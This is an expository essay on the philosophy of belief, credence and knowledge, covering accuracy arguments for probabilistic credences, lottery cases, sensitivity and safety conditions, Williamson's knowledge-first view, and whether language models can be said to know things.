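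Dualism also faces a dilemma posed by Kaplan. If acting on our beliefs leads to the same choices as acting on our credences, beliefs are superfluous, and if it leads to different choices, we should follow our credences. Dualists answer that nobody has time to do so. Suppose Anna's plan for the morning depends on ten things she is almost sure of. Keeping every possibility open would give her 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations to consider, whereas taking all ten for granted leaves one. Moon and Jackson give an example of how people might switch between relying on beliefs and relying on credences. If you had seen Rachel's coat in the office, you would simply tell a friend that Rachel is in. But if the police needed a list of everyone present during a murder, you would rely on your credence and say that you were fairly sure but not certain. On this account, you believed throughout that Rachel was in, whereas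 a threshold for belief that rises with the stakes implies that you stopped believing it when the police asked.

This shows that people simplify, but not that they use a separate attitude to do it. Ignoring a 1% chance may just be a way of handling credences, like rounding a price to the nearest pound. The dualist needs cases in which belief and credence diverge even for someone with unlimited time, so the argument depends heavily on how we judge Jake's case.

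### Is there any ungraded belief to explain?

Schwarz thinks that the whole debate rests on a confusion, and compares belief with desire to explain why. People want some things more than others, and decision theorists represent the strengths of their desires by numbers. Nobody asks whether these graded desires reduce to ungraded ones, because every desire has some strength. The word "desire" is ungraded, though, and we can ask how strong a desire must be before we use the word. Schwarz suggests that belief may be the same. "Anna believes that the pharmacy is open" would then be a rough description of her credences, and the remaining question would be what the sentence means.

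If this is right, the lottery paradox is evidence about the verb "believe", not about a hidden state of mind. We also wouldn't have to agree with Jeffrey's critics that ordinary talk is false. A person who says that it is cold outside isn't making a mistake, even though cold is always a matter of degree.

Holton compares belief with intention rather than desire. Anna's desire to visit the pharmacy can be stronger or weaker, but she either intends to go or she doesn't. Once she intends to go, she stops comparing the trip with other ways to spend the morning and gets ready to leave. If taking something to be true settles a question the way an intention settles what to do, belief is not just high credence. Schwarz's argument shows that we can't assume ungraded belief exists, but psychologists or philosophers could still find it, and the most promising place to look is how people plan.

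### Graded confidence and the facts

One might still think that credences are about how likely something is, while belief is about getting the facts right. If the pharmacy is shut, Anna's belief that it is open is false, but her credence of 0.95 isn't, because she allowed for the possibility that it was shut. Jackson lists roles that Jacob Ross and Mark Schroeder say credences can't fill, and one of them has to do with correctness.

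The philosophers James Joyce, in a 1998 paper, and Richard Pettigrew, in *Accuracy and the Laws of Credence* (2016), argue that credences can also be judged against the facts, but by degrees. The ideal credence is 1 in a truth and 0 in a falsehood, and a credence is more accurate the closer it is to this ideal. On the squared-error measure used in the Brier score, Anna's credence of 0.95 that the pharmacy is open has an error of 0.0025 if it is open and 0.9025 if it is shut.

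Joyce used this idea to explain why credences should obey the rules of probability. Dutch books show that someone with incoherent credences can lose money, but that is no reason for a person who cares only about the truth. Suppose again that Anna has a credence of 0.70 that the pharmacy is open and 0.45 that it is not. Compare this with the coherent pair 0.625 and 0.375:

| Credences | Total error if it is open | Total error if it is not |
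|---|---|---|
| 0.70 and 0.45 | 0.09 + 0.2025 = 0.2925 | 0.49 + 0.3025 = 0.7925 |
| 0.625 and 0.375 | 0.1406 + 0.1406 = 0.2813 | 0.3906 + 0.3906 = 0.7813 |

The coherent pair is closer to the truth whichever way things turn out. Anna can see this before she knows the outcome, so she has a reason to give up her pair that has nothing to do with money.

The result is general. A pair of credences can be represented as a point on a plane. If the pharmacy is open, the ideal point is (1, 0), and if not, it is (0, 1). The coherent pairs are the points on the straight line between these two. Moving from any point off the line to the nearest point on it brings us closer to both ends. If the credences add up to 1 + e, we make this move by subtracting e/2 from each, which lowers the total error by e²/2 whether or not the pharmacy is open. Here e is 0.15, so the reduction is 0.01125. A point on the line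 can't be improved in this way, because any move towards one end is a move away from the other. The same holds for credences in any finite number of propositions, with a more complicated figure in place of the line.

The argument depends on how we measure error. If we add up the plain distances instead of their squares, Anna's incoherent pair has a total error of 0.75 or 1.25, and so does the coherent pair, so neither beats the other. Plain distance isn't a proper scoring rule and rewards exaggeration, which is a good reason not to use it. But a critic may say that we reject it because it treats coherent credences badly, and that the argument therefore assumes part of its conclusion. Pettigrew tries to avoid this by deriving the squared error from more basic conditions, such as that the distance between two sets of credences should be the same in both directions. These conditions are plausible,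 but someone could still reject them.

We can score outright beliefs for accuracy too. If a true belief earns 1 point, having no opinion earns 0 and a false belief loses 19, then believing something has a positive expected score only when its probability is above 0.95. Kevin Dorst argued along these lines in 2019 that people who follow the Lockean thesis maximise their expected accuracy. The threshold is then not arbitrary, because it depends on how much worse it is to be wrong than to have no opinion.

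This also strengthens the case for dropping the combining rule. Someone who believes of each of the 100 lottery tickets that it will lose is right 99 times and wrong once, which scores 99 − 19 = 80 points whichever ticket wins. Someone with no opinion about any ticket scores 0. Holding these beliefs is therefore more accurate than holding none, even though they can't all be true. However, the calculation scores each belief separately, and someone who wants to use the beliefs together as premises needs them all to be true.

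So a thinker can have graded credences and still keep track of the facts. A weather forecaster who gives 0.9 to most of the wet days and 0.1 to most of the dry ones is tracking the weather, and wouldn't track it any better by rounding the numbers to "rain" and "no rain". A system that has credences but no outright beliefs may lack the ability to settle a question and move on, but that doesn't stop it from tracking the truth. Scoring a language model's probabilities against the facts doesn't show whether they are credences, since we can score any set of numbers this way. We may also want more from a thinker than high accuracy. A credence of 0.99 that your lottery ticket will lose is very likely to be close to the truth, but few people would say that you know it will lose.

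## What knowledge adds to a high credence

Knowledge is factive, which means that nobody can know something false. If the pharmacy is shut, Anna may believe with excellent reason that it is open, but she doesn't know it. Credence isn't factive, however high it is. Williamson (2020), in *Knowledge, Credence, and the Strength of Belief*, describes Lottie, who owns one of 10,000 tickets in a fair lottery. Her credence that it will lose is 0.9999, and she forms no outright belief either way. The ticket wins, yet Lottie has made no mistake, because the chance of losing was 0.9999.

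Even a credence of 1 doesn't guarantee truth. If someone could toss a fair coin forever, the probability of at least one tail would be 1. But an endless run of heads would still be possible, since it is as likely as any other particular sequence.

A true belief held for good reasons can also fall short of knowledge. In an example from Bertrand Russell, someone looks at a clock that reads noon and believes it is noon. The belief is true, but only by luck, because the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Edmund Gettier published similar cases in 1963, and philosophers have been trying ever since to say what else knowledge requires.

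### The lottery ticket and the newspaper

Suppose you hold one ticket in a lottery with a million tickets and one winner. The draw has taken place, but you haven't heard the result. Your credence that your ticket lost is 0.999999, you have good reason for it, and the ticket did lose. It still seems wrong to say you know it lost. Now suppose you read in the newspaper that the Chicago Bulls won last night's basketball game. If the paper prints the wrong winner once in a thousand games, you are a thousand times as likely to be wrong about the Bulls as about your ticket. Yet if someone asks whether you know who won, you will probably say yes.

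In *Knowledge, Assertion, and Lotteries*, DeRose (1996) imagines a billionaire who gives numbered tickets to a million people and then draws one number out of 100 million. There is a 99% chance that nobody wins, but it still seems that you don't know your ticket has lost. DeRose therefore rejects the explanation that you seem to lack this knowledge in ordinary lotteries because some ticket has to win.

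Most people share these judgements. In *Lottery judgments*, Ebert, Smith and Durbach (2018) asked people recruited online about Harry, whose lottery ticket has lost but who has only the odds to go on. In 81% of the answers, participants denied that Harry knew his ticket had lost. The share who said he knew barely changed with the size of the lottery, from 14% when the chance of winning was 1 in 10,000 to 17% when it was 1 in 10⁸⁰. But the share who thought his belief was justified rose from 82% to 97%. An earlier set of experiments, *Winners and Losers in the Folk Epistemology of Lotteries* (2014), found that people tend to say someone knows the ticket lost if they learn it from a news report.

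The measures used for forecasters show one difference between the two cases. Suppose one person gives every lottery ticket a probability of 0.999999 of losing. Another reads the newspaper results of many games between equally good teams and gives "the home team won" a probability of 0.999 or 0.001, depending on the reported result.

| | Lottery odds | Newspaper |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false | 1 | 0.999/0.001 = 999 |
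| Brier score | 0.000001 | 0.001 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.999 |

Both people are perfectly calibrated, and the one with the lottery odds has the better Brier score. But the odds are the same for every ticket, so this person, much like forecaster A, can't tell the winning ticket from the others, while the newspaper reader can tell wins from losses. Turri, in *Knowledge Attributions and Lottery Cases*, likewise reports that people treat information about a whole population differently from information about a particular ticket. Knowledge therefore seems to require something closer to discrimination than to calibration or overall accuracy.

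### Tracking the truth

Robert Nozick turned a similar idea into an account of knowledge in 1981. As Baumann (2008), in *Is Knowledge Safe?*, sets it out, a person knows that p if and only if

1. p is true
2. the person believes that p
3. if p were false, the person would not believe it
4. if p were true, the person would believe it.

Conditions 3 and 4 concern situations only slightly different from the actual one. Condition 3, usually called sensitivity, rules out knowledge in the lottery case. If your ticket had won, the odds would have been the same, and you would still believe it had lost. But if the Bulls had lost, the paper would have reported this, and you wouldn't believe they had won.

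Sensitivity also explains why you can know that your ticket lost after hearing the winning number on the radio. The announcer might have misread it, so some chance of error remains. But if your ticket had won, you would probably have heard your own number. DeRose doesn't accept Nozick's full account and uses sensitivity only to explain our judgements. He argues that we tend to deny that people know something if we think they would believe it even if it were false.

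DeRose's reservation is about inference. Suppose Anna, who has a lottery ticket, knows that she can't afford to buy a house this year. It follows that her ticket hasn't won the jackpot. Her belief about the house is sensitive, because if she could afford one, the reason would most likely be a pay rise or an inheritance that she would have heard about, but her belief about the ticket is not sensitive. On Nozick's account, she therefore knows that she can't afford a house but can't come to know that her ticket has lost, even though she can see that the second follows from the first. Nozick accepted this consequence, but most philosophers find it hard to believe. Hawthorne's *Knowledge and Lotteries* (2004) is about this puzzle.

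Mathematics is another problem for Nozick. There is no possible situation in which 42 × 17 isn't 714, so we can't ask what someone would believe if it were false. Later versions of the theory are meant to fix these faults. *Knowledge as Fact-Tracking True Belief* applies the condition to a person's reasons rather than to the belief itself, and argues that correct inference from known premises then always produces knowledge.

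### Not easily wrong

Another view is that knowledge must be safe, meaning that the person couldn't easily have been wrong. A belief is safe if there is no similar situation in which the person forms it in the same way and it is false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* names Williamson, Duncan Pritchard and Ernest Sosa as the main defenders of this view. The belief about the stopped clock isn't safe, because someone who looked a few minutes earlier or later would have got the time wrong.

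A belief can be sensitive without being safe. Suppose Mary takes her temperature with an unreliable thermometer that happens to show it correctly. If her temperature had been different, her son would have distracted her and she would have formed no belief about it, so her belief is sensitive. But it isn't safe, because in similar situations she would have trusted a wrong reading.

Conversely, your belief that you aren't a brain in a vat, fed false experiences by a computer, isn't sensitive, because you would still believe it if you were one. But the belief is safe if nothing like that could easily have happened. A safety condition therefore allows people to know the obvious consequences of what they know, which is its main advantage over Nozick's condition. It can also apply to mathematical beliefs if we count errors about similar claims. Someone who tosses a coin to decide whether to believe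 that 42 × 17 = 714 or that 32 ÷ 0.67 = 40 could easily have ended up believing the second, which is false, so they don't know the first even if the coin selects it.

The lottery is harder for this account. Your ticket would have won if a few balls had fallen differently, so your belief that it lost seems as if it could easily have been false. But if a chance of one in a million makes a belief unsafe, almost no belief about the future is safe. DeRose makes the difficulty worse with the example of a newspaper whose new printing process prevents most errors but reverses every score in one of the more than a million copies of each edition. Readers who knew this would still say that they knew from their copy that the Bulls had won. Yet you could pick up the bad copy as easily as you could hold the winning ticket, so the two beliefs appear to be equally safe. They differ in sensitivity, because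 if the Bulls had lost, your copy would almost certainly have reported it.

Williamson replies that safety isn't a matter of low probability. If you are safe from being shot by each person in a room, you are safe from being shot by anyone there, whereas many small risks can add up to a large one. But this leaves open which situations count as similar, and Williamson says we sometimes have to decide that by judging whether the person knows. Bogardus (2012), in *Knowledge Under Threat*, points out that such a circular condition can't have counterexamples.

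Critics have proposed several counterexamples to non-circular versions of the safety condition. In one, you drink a glass of pure water next to someone who has just won a lottery. If she had lost, she would have put a tasteless poison in your glass. You seem to know that the water is pure, although it nearly wasn't. Bogardus answers that the danger had passed before you formed the belief, and that a person who was nearly in danger may still be safe. He then gives his own counterexample. Broncano-Berrocal, in *Is Safety in Danger?*, replies that this counterexample shows only that safety must be relative to the method used to form the belief.

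### Knowledge as the starting point

Williamson concludes from the long series of failed definitions that knowledge cannot be defined in simpler terms. He proposes using it to explain other things, such as belief and evidence. On his account, to believe something is to be disposed to treat it as if you knew it, for instance by using it as a premise when deciding what to do, and your evidence is everything you know.

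On this view, Lottie's evidence includes the fact that her ticket has a 0.9999 chance of losing, but not the fact that it will lose. If you learn from the newspaper that the Bulls won, their win becomes part of your evidence, which then rules out a defeat. The two cases therefore differ in what the evidence is, rather than in how strongly it supports a conclusion.

The theory also explains why people want premises as well as probabilities. Someone who learns "A or B" from one source and "not A" from another can conclude B. If they only have a credence of 0.8 in each, the probability of B could be anything from 0.6 to 0.8.

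Some followers of this approach go further and hold that a belief is justified only if it is knowledge. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge-First Theories of Justification* lists objections to this view, including that it rules out justified false beliefs. Anna's belief that the pharmacy was open would have been unjustified just because the pharmacist fell ill without warning. Most participants in the lottery surveys also thought that Harry's belief was justified although he didn't know. One can accept Williamson's claim that knowledge has no definition without accepting this stronger thesis. Weaker theories that explain justified belief through possible knowledge avoid some of the objections but face new counterexamples, much as definitions of knowledge did after Gettier.

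Treating knowledge as basic also has a practical drawback. A researcher can test Nozick's conditions, at least roughly, by changing the facts and seeing whether the belief changes. Williamson's theory has no such list of conditions, so it is little help to anyone who doubts that a certain system knows things.

### Knowledge in degrees

All three accounts concern beliefs in propositions. Sarah Moss, in *Probabilistic Knowledge* (2018), argues that a credence can itself be knowledge. On her view, someone's 70% confidence that it will rain can be knowledge even if they have no further belief about chances. One reason to accept this is that credences, like beliefs, can be right by luck. Suppose a weather app froze last week while showing a 70% chance of rain, and today's actual forecast happens to be 70% too. Someone who relies on the app has a sensible credence but seems not to know that rain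 is 70% likely, just as the person with the stopped clock doesn't know that it is noon.

It is less clear how such knowledge could be factive. Neither rain nor dry weather would make a credence of 0.7 in rain false. Williamson's treatment of Lottie avoids this problem because it has her knowing an ordinary proposition about the chance of losing. On either view, knowing that a ticket will very probably lose isn't knowing that it will lose. A forecaster like A might therefore know that each of 100 statements has a 50% chance of being true without knowing that any particular one is true.

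No single threshold of credence explains why 0.999 is enough to know the basketball result but 0.999999 isn't enough for the lottery, or why odds of 1 in 10⁸⁰ persuaded hardly anyone that Harry knew. This is a problem for a philosopher who thinks that credences are all we need, and who could reply that "know" just marks a practical threshold. On that view, "Anna knows the pharmacy is open" would mean that her credence is high enough to act on without checking. The view does fit the way people retreat from "I know" to "probably" when pressed about misprints.

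The reply works better with an extra condition, that the credence would have been much lower if the claim had been false. If the Bulls had lost, your credence that they won would almost certainly have been 0.001 instead of 0.999, but if your ticket had won, your credence that it lost would still have been 0.999999. The condition therefore gives the usual verdict in both cases without assuming outright belief. It has the same problem with inference as Nozick's account, but it shows that someone can treat belief as a matter of degree and still distinguish knowledge from high confidence.

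### What accuracy depends on

The case for credences rests partly on accuracy, since a rational person should have the credences that they expect to be closest to the truth. For a credence c in a proposition, the expected error is

Σ P(w) × (c − v(w))²

The sum covers the possible situations w, P(w) is the person's credence in each, and v(w) is 1 if the proposition is true in w and 0 if it is false. Deciding which situations to include is difficult. Water is H₂O in every situation that is really possible, so if the sum covers only those, even someone who has never heard of chemistry should be certain that it is.

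Hannes Leitgeb and Richard Pettigrew proposed in 2010 that the standard for credences should include the situations that are possible as far as the person can tell. Philosophers usually understand these as the situations that the person's knowledge doesn't rule out. But then the standard depends on knowledge, so credences can't replace knowledge.

Including only these situations also has an odd result. Suppose a friend who is nearly always right tells you two hockey scores, one correct and one wrong. You know the correct one, so you should be certain of it but not of the other, although you have equally good reason to accept both. This is an objection to letting knowledge determine what is possible, and it applies equally to Williamson's view that a person's evidence is whatever they know. A defender of credences can avoid it by including every situation the person hasn't ruled out in their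 own thinking, whether or not they knew enough to rule it out. Pettigrew later used a notion of this kind. The argument therefore defeats only one way of measuring expected accuracy, and perhaps not the best one. Scoring a credence after the event doesn't require a set of possible situations, but the scorer has to know what happened.

### The view from inside

When someone asks Anna whether she believes the pharmacy is open, she thinks about the pharmacy, the day and the opening hours rather than searching her mind for a belief. The philosopher Gareth Evans made this point in 1982 with the example of a third world war. To answer whether you believe there will be one, you consider the same facts as you would to answer whether there will be one. Philosophers call this the transparency of belief.

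A puzzle that G. E. Moore noticed has the same source. "It is raining, but I don't believe it" could easily be true, yet nobody can sensibly say it. Williamson thinks that "Peter will come, but I don't know that he will" is similarly absurd for someone who fully believes he will. If Williamson is right, people who fully believe something also take themselves to know it, even when they are wrong.

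This is why someone who tried to list which of their beliefs are facts would list all of them. People may also know something without being able to tell that they know it. Williamson argues for this using gradual changes. If you look at a pencil on a desk and slowly walk backwards, you know at first that it is a pencil and end up guessing, but you can't identify the step at which you stopped knowing.

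A person who says "I know" is therefore making a fallible judgement, just as a model is when it labels an answer "True". But the person can then do things that a model without tools cannot. Anna can phone the pharmacy, and nobody would answer if it were shut, so the call can make her belief sensitive to the facts. She may also remember that she got the opening hours from an old sign on the door. If she hears that the hours have changed, she then knows which belief to doubt and which other beliefs depended on it.

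People often forget where they learned something, so the difference between people and language models in recalling sources is one of degree. However, pretraining adjusts a model's parameters without attaching a source to each fact. Researchers can sometimes trace an answer to training passages, but the model doesn't normally consult those passages when it answers. With web search, it can cite the page it used.

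### Asking whether language models know

We can apply sensitivity and safety to a model's answers if we set aside whether it has beliefs. If Australia had made Melbourne its capital, encyclopedia writers would have recorded that, and a model trained on their text would presumably answer "Melbourne". Its answer "Canberra" is therefore sensitive to the fact because the writers were, just as your answer about the Bulls is sensitive to the result because the newspaper reported it. Safety is harder to achieve. A base model that answers "Canberra" in 34 of 50 replies could easily have answered "Sydney", so even its correct replies aren't safe. A lucky guess at someone's birthday is neither sensitive nor safe.

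Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists. The respondents rated five definitions of knowledge:

| Knowledge is | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|
| True belief | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| Justified true belief | 47% agreed, 34% disagreed | 57% agreed |
| Something basic, with no definition in other terms | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
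| Belief that comes from intellectual virtue, such as aiming at the truth | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Belief that helps to make correct predictions | 60% disagreed | 31% agreed, 36% disagreed |

Only 11% of the philosophers said that language models know things now, and 54% said they don't. The computer scientists were almost evenly split, with 34% saying yes and 31% no. More people in both groups thought models could know things in theory (24% of the philosophers and 55% of the computer scientists).

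These figures are a rough guide at best. Eleven per cent of the philosophers is about six people, and they were judging the models of 2024. The list leaves out tracking and safety, and wrongly credits Nozick with defining knowledge as justified true belief. The low rating for knowledge as something basic is weak evidence about Williamson's theory, because Fierro and colleagues describe it as making truth relative to the person who knows. Williamson holds that nobody can know a falsehood, but for language models they translate his theory as having a statement in a "knowledge bank", which on one reading would include anything a model outputs, true or false.

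Whether a model knows a fact can depend on the definition of knowledge. Fierro and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B whether platypuses are mammals, and it answered yes. It also answered that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals don't, which together imply that platypuses aren't mammals. The model didn't know that platypuses are mammals under a strict version of the true-belief definition, which requires a belief to be consistent with all the others. It did know under the definition of knowledge as justified true belief, because it could give a correct explanation. The strict version seems too demanding, since many people who know that platypuses are mammals would also say that mammals don't lay eggs if asked about mammals in general.
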